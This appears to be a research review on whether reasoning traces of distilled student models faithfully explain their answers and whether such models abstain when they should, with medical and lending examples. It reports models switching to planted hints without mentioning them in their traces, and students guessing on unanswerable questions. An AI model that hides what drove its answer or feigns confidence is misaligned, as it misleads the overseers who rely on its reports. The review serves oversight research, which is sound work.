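A doctor who reads a student model's reasoning may want to know why the model gave its answer, and a regulator may want that explanation on file. A step audit can't explain the answer, because a statement in the reasoning can be true without influencing it. Researchers have looked for that influence in four ways: watching the answer form as the model writes, editing the trace, planting a hint in the question, and examining the numbers inside the model.

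The results of interpretability methods are confusing unless we distinguish three properties of a reasoning trace. A model uses a trace causally if changing the text would change the answer. The trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and true if its statements are correct.

Suppose a referral letter suggests a clot in the lung. The student model's reasoning trace supports that diagnosis with the patient's swollen calf and fast pulse, and doesn't mention the letter. Every statement in the trace may be true, and the answer may depend on the argument. But if a letter suggesting pneumonia would have led the model to produce an argument for pneumonia instead, the trace leaves out the main reason for the answer.

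### Watching the answer form

To see when a model settles on an answer, researchers cut off its reasoning trace after each step, ask it to answer, and record the probability it gives each option. If the final answer has a high probability before the first step and keeps it throughout, the trace probably did little to produce it.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and final answers of three models distilled from R1, three instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The multiple-choice questions ranged from everyday knowledge to law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. The final answer differed from the first in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

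The students therefore relied on their traces far more than the other models did, but that doesn't mean they reasoned better. The instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy, and the students started out much less certain. A random guess among four options will differ from the final answer 75% of the time, so a rate of 65% is close to what we would expect from a student that can barely answer until it has written something.

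The change rate doesn't measure faithfulness. A student model can work out its answer step by step in the trace and still omit something that influenced it. A low rate also doesn't prove that the trace played no part in the answer, because a model can weigh the alternatives and return to its first choice. QwQ-32B's probabilities moved noticeably during its traces even when its answer stayed the same.

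The students' confidence often jumped at the last step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues read as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. But the jump could also occur if the last step simply states the conclusion, because a model that has just written "so the answer is B" will favour B regardless of what came before.

This method has a large advantage for unfamiliar cases because nobody needs to know the right answers. A hospital could run it on its own rare or incomplete cases and compare the results with those for routine ones. If the student's answers hardly change on the unusual cases, its traces for those cases are less likely to explain the answers. The hospital would need to write a list of options for each case, though, because the method works by comparing options.

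### Why a student can depend on false steps

In the medical step audit by Jiang and colleagues, the main judge flagged about half of the student's steps as wrong. A single model could make that many errors and still depend heavily on the steps it writes, because a false step can influence its answer. But the two studies tested different students, and the one in the audit wrote much shorter traces than R1's students do.

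Suppose a student model is asked to diagnose a patient with a swollen calf, sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in and no fever. It writes that pneumonia never causes pain on breathing in, rules pneumonia out and correctly diagnoses a clot in the lung. The claim about pneumonia is false, since pneumonia often causes such pain, but without that claim the model might have diagnosed pneumonia instead.

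The next patient has the same pain, a fever and pneumonia. If the student applies the same rule, it eliminates the right answer. The student would have received full marks on an examination that included only the first patient.

False reasoning steps are more dangerous when the student model builds its answer from the trace. An error can then affect the answer in every case where the false rule applies, whereas an error in an unused trace can only mislead a reader. A hospital is most likely to discover such errors on patients unlike those in the test.

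To separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, an expert could replace one false step with a corrected version, let the student continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. This would be especially informative for cases the student got right, because accuracy scores don't reflect false steps when the final answer is correct.

### Changing a step in the middle

Several research groups have run the reverse experiment, inserting an error and observing the effect. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) used 198 graduate-level science questions and 88 questions about world facts to test four models distilled from R1 and two 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning.

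One of their edits inserts a step that restates the options with the labels moved, so that the text of option A now appears beside B. If the trace originally concluded A, it should still conclude A if it explicitly corrects the mistake, and B otherwise. A trace that concludes A without correcting the mistake fails the test, because a reader who followed it line by line would expect B.

The researchers also edited the end of the trace. R1's students write a trace and then a separate response, which usually explains the answer again. The edited trace concludes in favour of another option, either with a bare assertion or with a plausible argument. The researchers then checked whether the response gave that option, and whether the answer was the same when the model had to give it immediately, with no explanation. The table shows the averages on the science questions.

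| Model | Inserted step handled consistently | Answer matched the edited conclusion | Same answer with and without an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1's 7B student | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| R1's 8B student | 46% | 44% | 68% |
| R1's 14B student | 55% | 46% | 71% |
| R1's 32B student | 58% | 41% | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 20% | 84% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 56% | 30% | 67% |

Larger students handled the inserted steps more consistently, but even the best did this only slightly more than half the time. The 32B student handled 63% of the steps consistently when the relabelled options came in a step that looked like a second thought, compared with 46% when they came as ordinary forward reasoning.

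Low scores in the middle column aren't necessarily bad. When the trace ended with a bare assertion, the 32B student's normal response agreed with it only 17% of the time. Ignoring an unsupported last line is sensible, and Xiong and colleagues point out that it can improve accuracy. But it also means that a supervisor who reads the trace may see a different conclusion from the one the patient gets.

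The last column shows a clearer problem. In about a third of cases, the 32B student's answer depended on whether it wrote an explanation after the trace, so some of the reasoning happened outside the part labelled as reasoning. A reviewer has to read both the trace and the explanation. Ordinary software can also compare the option named at the end of the trace with the one in the response and flag any mismatch. These rates come from tampered traces, so mismatches are probably much rarer in normal use.

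Further training can change these results. Skywork's developers made their model by continuing to train R1's 32B student with reinforcement learning. Its answers matched the edited conclusions 30% of the time on the science questions, compared with 41% for the original student, and 50% of the time on the factual ones, compared with 82%. A hospital that updates its student therefore can't assume an earlier result still holds. The absolute numbers also call for some caution, because the researchers had every model always choose its most likely token, which DeepSeek advises against for its students.

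### Recovery on problems the model can already solve

A second set of editing experiments looks more reassuring. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted models' own traces at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some interruptions were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step or an invented fact. The model then continued eight times from each edited trace, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five answers were right.

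Most models, including R1's students from 7B upwards, recovered nearly every time. The 1.5B student was the weakest, and it also needed the most extra text to recover. A stray Wikipedia paragraph made its traces more than seven times as long on average.

The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. About 15% of sentences in these traces normally express doubt, but only about 7% did in the rewritten parts. The models then continued in the same confident style, often shortening the rest of the trace by more than half. After most of the other interruptions, the models wrote things like "Wait, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

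Robustness depended more on which model continued a trace than on the quality of the existing trace. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the edited traces it continued from the 1.5B student. The student was robust on 67% of those it continued from QwQ-32B, about the same as on its own traces.

But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. This was a reasonable way to ensure that any new failure came from the edit, but it meant that each model had the knowledge to spot the inserted error. A student may lack that knowledge in an unfamiliar case. When Thapa and colleagues planted a wrong first guess in medical traces, without limiting the test to solved questions, even their best student lost about a fifth of its accuracy.

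The ability to spot errors also varies with the task. On a test of finding the first wrong step in somebody else's reasoning, the 32B model distilled from R1 succeeded 89% of the time in arithmetic, the kind of work that dominated its training, and 31% of the time in logical deduction. GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 44% in arithmetic and 41% in logical deduction.

To support a claim about unfamiliar cases, an editing test would have to include cases that the student sometimes gets wrong, and someone who knows the field would have to write the inserted mistakes. A doctor might insert a wrong dose limit, or a lawyer might insert an English rule into an analysis of Scots law. Testers should record whether the student corrects the mistake in writing and whether its final answer stays right. If a false dose limit is left uncorrected in the trace, the record of the reasoning is wrong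 even when the final answer is right.

### Planting a hint

Editing a trace shows what happens when the text changes, but it can't reveal an influence that never appeared in the text. To test for such influences, researchers ask a question normally, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

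Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases of a model switching to the hinted answer. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Young lists none of the models as distilled, but they include R1, which scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier Anthropic study. Young attributes the higher figure to blunter hints, possible changes to the hosted model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

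The share of traces found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the cases, it classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models, classified 82.6% of the same traces that way. For the professor hint, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%.

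Two methods of marking can disagree about the same trace. For example, a trace may read "the professor thinks C, but let me check for myself" and then argue for C on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. Sonnet had to judge whether the argument depended on the professor, and a reasonable judgement could be no. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models by the phrase-and-panel method but seventh by Sonnet's judgement, so the choice of method also changes which model looks best. A developer's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" means very little unless the developer also gives the hints and the marking rule.

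How often traces acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Sonnet judged that traces acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. A single rate therefore cannot describe how often traces acknowledge all the influences on an answer.

Many products show users the answer but hide the reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer and searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

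| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A hospital that saves just the answers would lose the only sign of the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. The share varies by model. The hint appeared only in the trace in 24% of cases for R1 and 93% for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, and it never appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

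These figures are rough because the search terms included common words such as "consistent", "pattern" and "source". A science trace of several thousand words may well contain "consistent with" for reasons unrelated to any hint, and a short answer is less likely to, so the search probably exaggerates the difference between trace and answer. But the search would also miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems to know the subject".

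### Hints and distilled students

Lewis-Lim and colleagues combined hints with their measurements of confidence, and their results for students are the best demonstration that a trace can influence a model's answer without faithfully reporting the reasons for it. If a hint alone fixed the answer, the hinted option should have a high probability before the trace begins. In R1's 7B and 8B students it often didn't. The probability rose as the student wrote, so the trace was helping to produce the hinted answer even though it never acknowledged the hint.

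The reasoning models did roughly the opposite. QwQ's confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed high, even in traces that acknowledged the hint. Those traces accurately described the hint's influence but had little effect on the answer.

An organisation can't treat evidence that a student model's reasoning traces affect its answers as evidence that the traces are complete, or the reverse. If the answers change when the traces change, a regulator knows that the traces matter but doesn't know whether they mention everything else that matters.

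Similar hints occur naturally in hospitals and law firms. A referral letter contains a suspected diagnosis, and a client's email contains the conclusion the client wants. A tester can run each case with and without the suggestion and measure how often the answer changes. This measures the suggestion's influence directly, without relying on the trace, and works equally well on unusual and routine cases. A student model may rely more on suggestions in cases that its training covers less well, but paired tests would be needed to confirm this.

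Checking whether the traces acknowledge the suggestion takes more cases, because only the changed answers count. If a suggestion changes 30% of answers, 200 pairs yield 60 traces to check. An acknowledgement rate of 75% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Even a rate of 100% would apply only to the suggestion that the tester planted. The student might also respond to the patient's age, the length of the note or the order of the options, and its traces may not mention these influences even if they acknowledge a suggestion in a referral letter.

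### Attention and patching

Looking inside a model could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the text happens to mention. The simplest internal evidence is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each gives every earlier token a weight.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined the attention heads of the 1.5B, 7B and 8B models distilled from R1. The models attended substantially to the reasoning trace while writing the answer. Some heads in the middle layers moved through the trace in order as the answer progressed, starting near the beginning. This movement often ended near a word such as "wait", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it.

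Attention weights show how strongly a model attends to each part of a text, but even a heavily weighted part can have no effect on the answer. Activation patching tests whether it has one. Suppose an intermediate result is 7 in one trace and 8 in another. The researcher runs the model on both and copies the activations at the position of the 8 into the run with the 7. If the answer changes to fit the 8, information from that position must have reached the answer.

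In a controlled setting, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the activations of key reasoning tokens could flip the students' answers. The information appeared to travel through the middle layers. This agrees with behavioural evidence from a set of mathematics problems, where a trace raised the students' accuracy by about 10 points and R1's by about 5. The comparison may understate the value of reasoning, because the models without a trace were still instructed to reason step by step in their answers.

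Patching gives the strongest evidence of causal use here, but it needs two versions of a problem that differ in one known place. These are easy to make in arithmetic, but for a ward note somebody would have to write a matched pair in which changing a single finding also changes the right diagnosis. A hospital with such pairs could simply run the student model on both notes and compare the answers. Patching would also show where in the model the effect occurs, which is useful to researchers but seldom to doctors.

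### What distillation changed inside the student

Another approach compares a student with its base model to find out what distillation added. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. For a given token, let $a^{B}$ and $a^{S}$ be the activations of the base model and the student. Feature $k$ is active to the degree

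$$f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_k^{B}\cdot a^{B} + e_k^{S}\cdot a^{S} + b_k\right),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the crosscoder learns $e_k^{B}$, $e_k^{S}$ and $b_k$. Leaving out a constant, it then rebuilds each model's activations from the same features:

$$a^{B} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{B}, \qquad a^{S} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{S}.$$

Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once, so that each feature tends to stand for something recognisable. The sizes of $d_k^{B}$ and $d_k^{S}$ then show which model the feature belongs to, through the ratio

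$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{S}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{B}\rVert + \lVert d_k^{S}\rVert}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a ratio near 1 means it is almost unique to the student.

Baek and Tegmark tested three R1 students and found that each shared most of the 32,768 features with its base model. The features most specific to the student included some that were active when it doubted or verified its work. When the researchers switched off features linked to words such as "wait" and "therefore", the student became less likely to write those words, while the base model barely changed. Strengthening one feature made the student check its answer to "What is 5−1?" over and over.

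This is good evidence that distillation added mechanisms for writing in a certain way, but it doesn't show that those mechanisms find errors. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which many supposed reasoning features became active when researchers inserted a few cue words into text that contained no reasoning.

A crosscoder also uses most of its capacity to represent what the two models have in common. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) modelled only the difference. They replaced part of each layer in R1's 7B student with the matching part of its base model, and trained a small add-on to make up for what was missing. Every feature in the add-on therefore relates to something that distillation changed.

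Only about 9% of these features had an obvious connection with reasoning behaviour such as reconsidering an assumption. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to mathematical, scientific or programming content. Removing the reasoning features shortened responses by 4,422 tokens on average and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the content features shortened them by only 1,186 tokens but still lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Distillation therefore seems to have changed how the student handles mathematics and science as well as its style. This fits the earlier finding that R1's 7B student could solve problems its base model almost never solved.

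About 2.5% of the features accounted for the student's hesitation. Removing them from the version with the add-on cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. But von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped models recover after something had gone wrong, and R1's 7B student did much worse on competition problems after training on confident traces. Removing hesitation may therefore do harm mainly on questions where the student's reasoning tends to go wrong. A developer who edits a student's internals and then checks it only on familiar benchmarks could miss the damage.

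### Where students store a thinking style

Kim and colleagues looked for where in its parameters a student model stores what it learned. They made a series of teachers by blending a reasoning model with a model that gives short answers, so that at some point in the series the teachers stopped writing out their reasoning. They trained small students on each teacher's solutions using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and stores everything new in a compact update.

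Students of the teachers that still thought aloud had part of this update in common, roughly 5 to 8 of its 16 main directions. The researchers could delete that part by projection. If $\Delta W$ is the update and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, the edited update is

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W.$$

After the deletion, the number of words such as "wait" that the students produced fell on average to 3–4% of its previous level. The effect carried over from the mathematics problems used in training to grade-school arithmetic and graduate-level science. Most findings about models' internals are tested on less material beyond the original than this.

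The effect is not always specific to the shared part of the update. With one of the three sets of teachers, deleting random directions of the update left only 4% of the hesitation words, nearly the same as deleting the shared part. The shared part stood out clearly from the update's strongest directions in only four of the nine teacher-student combinations. All the students had at most about a billion parameters, and most scored lower after training than before.

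Long reasoning is not necessarily a sign of care. For students of the teachers that thought aloud most, deleting the shared part raised average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the untrained students' 26.9%. These students had learned to appear deliberate, and it made them less accurate. R1's larger students clearly learned more than that, but a reader can't tell the difference by counting how often a trace contains "wait".

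These comparisons describe what training changed on average, over text similar to the text used to find the features. They don't explain individual answers. To support a claim about unfamiliar cases, such as incomplete loan files, researchers would need to show that the same features are active there for the same reasons, and that switching them off has the predicted effect.

### Will an internal detector work on new cases?

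A hospital would have more use for a detector that reads the student's internals and warns when the trace doesn't reflect them. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a distilled reasoning model. For each sentence of a trace, the detector maps which internal features influenced a few important tokens. It then compares the sequence of maps with the sequence of sentences and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness.

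The detector was right on 69–78% of traces across four sets of questions, which was generally better than methods that only edit the text or ask another model to judge it. At that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms where unfaithful traces are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful, a detector that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the rest gives 75 correct warnings and 225 false ones.

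The detectors performed unevenly on new subjects. A detector trained on biology questions worked as well on logic puzzles as one trained on logic puzzles. When either the training or the test subject was algebra, most detectors scored less than half as high as one trained on the test subject. A user could not have predicted from the design which transfers would work.

A probe can also become unreliable partway through a single trace. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks how several models, including R1's 32B student, represent the actions in a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names. The representations kept changing until about 7,000 tokens into the trace. A probe trained on the early part of a trace might therefore be inaccurate on the later part, and unusual cases may well produce longer traces than the ones used to train it. This risk applies to the error probe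 in the medical step audit and to probes used to decide when a model should abstain.

The fair test is to fix the detector and its warning threshold on familiar cases, then run both unchanged on unfamiliar cases with known labels. Experts can label factual errors, but they can't label faithfulness just by reading the text, because it depends on what happens inside the model. Shen and colleagues used labels from people who looked for visible signs in the text, such as a justification that seemed to come after the decision. A detector trained on those labels learns to predict readers' judgments, which may be wrong about what caused the decision.

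Planted hints avoid this problem because the tester knows what changed the answer. A developer could train a detector on familiar cases with planted hints, then test it on unfamiliar cases with a different kind of hint. None of these studies did that with a distilled student. Until someone does, a regulator who wants to know whether a referral letter changed a diagnosis will learn more from rerunning the case without the letter than from examining the trace or the activations.

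## Whether a student can tell when it should not answer

A hospital can tolerate a student model that fails on unusual patients if the model refers those patients to a doctor. This requires a signal in each case that shows whether to trust the student's answer. The signal might be a refusal by the student, a confidence score, disagreement among repeated answers, or a probe of the student's activations.

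### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the student's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of giving it is $p - c(1-p)$. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good ($c = 9$), the student should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. If the harm and the good are equal ($c = 1$), the threshold is 0.5.

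Abstaining usually carries a penalty too, because a doctor then has to take the case. If that penalty is $a$, the threshold falls to $(c-a)/(1+c)$, which is 0.8 when $c = 9$ and $a = 1$.

The same rule applies to missing information. If a lender's file omits the borrower's current debt and the best guess is right 70% of the time, guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 times the reward for a right one. If the penalty is larger, the student should ask for the figure.

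The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. Consider again the student that is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and suppose it reports 90% confidence every time. With $c = 4$ the threshold is 0.8, so it answers everything. Each familiar case is worth $0.9 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and each unfamiliar one $0.6 - 4 \times 0.4 = -1$. In the clinic where 30% of cases are unfamiliar, the average is

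$$0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.05.$$

If the student abstained on the unfamiliar cases, the average would be 0.35, seven times as much.

Correcting the average confidence doesn't help. The student is right on 81% of the clinic's cases, so a developer could lower every confidence score to 81% and the student would be perfectly calibrated on average. But 81% is above the threshold, so the student would still answer every case and the value would stay at 0.05. The scores have to be lower on the cases the student gets wrong. The medical student model in the step audit became better calibrated after distillation, but it was tested on examination questions like those it trained on, so the result is weak evidence about its calibration on unfamiliar patients.

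### Distilled students abstain less often

A question such as "My dog was prescribed 5 mg per kilo; how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison, from 20 datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a key fact, as the dog question does. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the training data ended, or have no known answer. To make unanswerable mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence of ordinary test questions.

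A response counted as an abstention if the model declined to answer, asked for the missing fact, or answered with a clear caveat. The main score is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. The first four rows below compare two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The last two compare a model before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

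| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1's 70B student, built from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B, built from it | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 79% | 66% |

Both reasoning models are distilled students, and both gained a little accuracy but lost 20 to 28 points of recall. Recall fell further for s1.1, even though its developers trained it on only about 1,000 of R1's traces, compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used. At these average rates, if 100 of a lender's files lacked a deciding fact, R1's 70B student would answer 54 of them anyway and Llama would answer 34.

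Tülu 3's recall fell by one point at 70 billion parameters and two at 8 billion after reinforcement learning. That stage was much lighter than the training that produced R1, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so a model can evidently be trained to reason without losing 20 points.

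Parts of the set-up may have pushed the students towards answering. The researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, and for s1.1 they also inserted the words "Final Answer". A small Llama model then classified each response as an abstention or not. Its judgements matched people's on 88% of a test sample, but the responses in that sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The token limit can't explain everything, because on two sets of arithmetic problems R1's 70B student often finished reasoning within 512 tokens and still abstained much less than Llama.

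The medical results are worse, and distillation explains little of this. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about patients from a set called MediQ and deleted everything about the patient. A question might then ask for the best treatment and list the options without describing the patient. Even leading models of the time declined to answer almost none of these questions, so a hospital couldn't solve this problem by replacing the student with its base model. The multiple-choice format encourages models to pick an option, so the same models might do better on an incomplete ward note.

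Size didn't help either. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

### Doubt in the trace and certainty in the answer

The students often detected that something was wrong. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read their reasoning traces as well as their answers, but the students still gave definite answers. In one example, s1.1 made up the missing part of a word problem and then solved the completed problem.

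A hospital that referred every case in which the trace expresses doubt would also refer cases the student could answer, because students express doubt about those too. Counting doubt in the trace as abstention lowered precision, the share of apparent abstentions that were justified, most of all for models such as s1.1 that write "wait" and criticise their own work at length. An ordinary response from R1's 7B student contains many such hesitations. An alarm would have to distinguish "wait, let me check the sum" from "the question doesn't give her weight". The second kind of remark is worth looking for, and a second model could search traces for it, but someone would need to measure how often it raises false alarms on complete files.

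Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not make it better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the model with reasoning limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose with the limit, but its abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer, stayed flat on one set of arithmetic problems and fell on another. A hospital that raises the token limit to get better answers should therefore repeat its abstention tests.

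### News from after the training data ended

A student should decline to answer a question about a rule made after its training ended, unless the prompt supplies the rule's text. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, ran a similar test with news questions. One set dated from 2023, before every model's training cutoff, and the other from August to December 2025, after every cutoff. A model that can tell when a question falls outside its training data should refuse many more of the later questions than the earlier ones.

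| Models | Refused, 2023 questions | Refused, late-2025 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned models | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| "Reinforcement learning" models | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| R1's 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B students | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| s1.1 models | 73.6% | 77.4% |

Kini and colleagues call the last group "supervised fine-tuning" and the one above it "distillation", but R1 generated the training traces for both. The reinforcement learning group also consists of distilled models. One of the three, DeepScaleR, is R1's 1.5B student after further training, and the other two are versions of Qwen3-4B, which was itself distilled. Because these three groups all involve distillation, the table can't show which training method is best.

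The distilled students failed in two ways. R1's students answered nearly everything, and the s1.1 models refused nearly everything. Neither group distinguished old news from new, as refusal rates rose between the two sets by only 3 points for R1's students and 4 for s1.1, compared with 12 for the instruction-tuned models. A buyer who saw only the late-2025 results would think s1.1 was the most cautious choice.

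The 14B R1 student is the extreme case, refusing one of 230 late-2025 questions while the comparable Qwen model refused 56 (counts inferred from the percentages). For about 23% of the questions, the student's response either matched the right answer exactly or contained it somewhere in the text. At that success rate, answering is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 0.3 times the benefit of a right one, which is true for few organisations.

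Reinforcement learning after distillation didn't restore the missing refusals. DeepScaleR refused 32 of the 230 questions, and the R1 student it came from refused 31.

These figures are less certain than those from AbstentionBench. The prompt told every model to give only the exact answer, which discourages "I don't know". Every model gave an exactly matching answer to fewer than 15% of questions in either set, so many responses were in the wrong form, and some of the "refusals" may be too. In a separate test of moral judgement, the smallest s1.1 model was scored as refusing every harmless question, then as refusing none when the prompt included five worked examples, which looks more like confusion about the format than caution. R1's small students also started from base models without instruction training, so the comparison shows how the products differ but cannot isolate the effect of distillation.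 AbstentionBench compared the 70B student with the Llama model it started from, so that student's 20-point loss is better evidence of distillation's effect.

Kini and colleagues suggest that developers report how far a reasoning model's output has drifted from that of its instruction-tuned counterpart, as a warning sign. They measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. On the news questions, it was 294 for the smallest s1.1 model but 12.3 for R1's 1.5B student, slightly less than the 13.4 that ordinary instruction tuning alone had produced. Yet the R1 student refused less than half as many late-2025 questions as its counterpart. A large drift is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but a small drift does not show that the model still refuses when it should.

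### Does overconfidence come from the teacher?

There is reason to expect a distilled student to answer when it should not. If training rewards a right answer with 1 and anything else with 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. A teacher trained this way learns to always answer. The filter that selects the student's training data then adds to the problem. If the teacher guesses blindly on a four-option question, about a quarter of its attempts will pick the right option and pass the filter, and each one trains the student to reach a firm conclusion that the teacher had no grounds for.

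The argument that students learn to guess from their teachers is stronger than the direct evidence for it. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (*Distillation Traps and Guards*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to alter two teachers so that students would learn badly from them, which companies could do to protect their models. The altered Qwen3-8B teacher still answered 84% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, but the accuracy of its 1.7-billion-parameter student fell from 74% to 26%. The researchers read answers from the damaged students and found many that were fluent but wrong. They suggest that the students had picked up a habit of guessing that the teachers had learned from rewards.

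That is a hypothesis about students of sabotaged teachers, and the researchers didn't compare the students' confidence with their accuracy. A hospital can't use it to predict how overconfident an ordinary student will be.

More usefully, the same paper found that ordinary teachers often score a wrong attempt above a right one. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each question from a student and compared the scores that right and wrong attempts at the same question would get from the teacher in on-policy distillation. With Qwen3-8B as teacher, a wrong attempt scored higher on 36–39% of mathematics questions, 48% of questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and 60% of those from a broad graduate-level test. On the graduate-level test, the figure was 66% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher and 38% with a Gemma teacher.

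This is a plausible way for students that train on their own text to become overconfident. On questions of knowledge, the teacher's probabilities can reward a wrong answer that sounds right, which makes the student more confident in it. R1's students never received this kind of feedback, so the filter is the more likely cause of their overconfidence.

### Finance questions with a premise removed

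Lenders routinely deal with incomplete files. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this problem from 1,178 questions in English and Chinese, modelled on professional exams in investment and accounting. They wrote 842 versions that each left out a necessary premise, such as the interest-rate outlook, the valuation method, a limit in a loan agreement, or the applicable accounting standard. Two annotators checked that each altered question still read naturally but no longer had a unique answer.

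One original question states that a bond's yield will fall by 25 hundredths of a percentage point. The altered version omits that number and asks for it, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with a stated confidence of 85. With $c = 4$, the threshold rule would have accepted that answer. In a third version, "none of the above" replaced one option. The model wrote that it couldn't answer the question and then said that 20 seemed right, much as the distilled students had expressed doubt and answered anyway.

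The scores are hard to interpret. The paper reports that performance consistently drops when conditions are missing, and R1's accuracy did fall on the English questions, from 76.5% to 72.8%. But the accuracy of DianJin-R1-32B, a distilled finance model, rose from 73.0% to 88.3% on the English questions and from 13.8% to 77.7% on the Chinese ones. A score of 13.8% on complete accounting questions seems too low for a finance model, so it probably reflects the answer format or the limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

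A rise from 73% to 88% doesn't show that DianJin detected the missing premises. In the bond example, the four options don't include "insufficient information". Dai and colleagues' paired questions are the right kind for a lender, who should count how often a student asks for the missing premise and how often it asks for more information when the question is complete.

### Asking several times

If a student gives different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Entropy turns this into a number. If a share $q_i$ of the sampled answers says $i$, the entropy is

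$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i.$$

Five identical answers give 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61.

Strict agreement thresholds work poorly with small samples. Five answers can't show agreement between 80% and 100%, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all five to match. A student that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will still pass that check about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Repeated sampling also can't expose a mistake that a student makes consistently, such as applying English law to every Scots contract. R1's 8B student made stable mistakes of this kind on the cancer questions.

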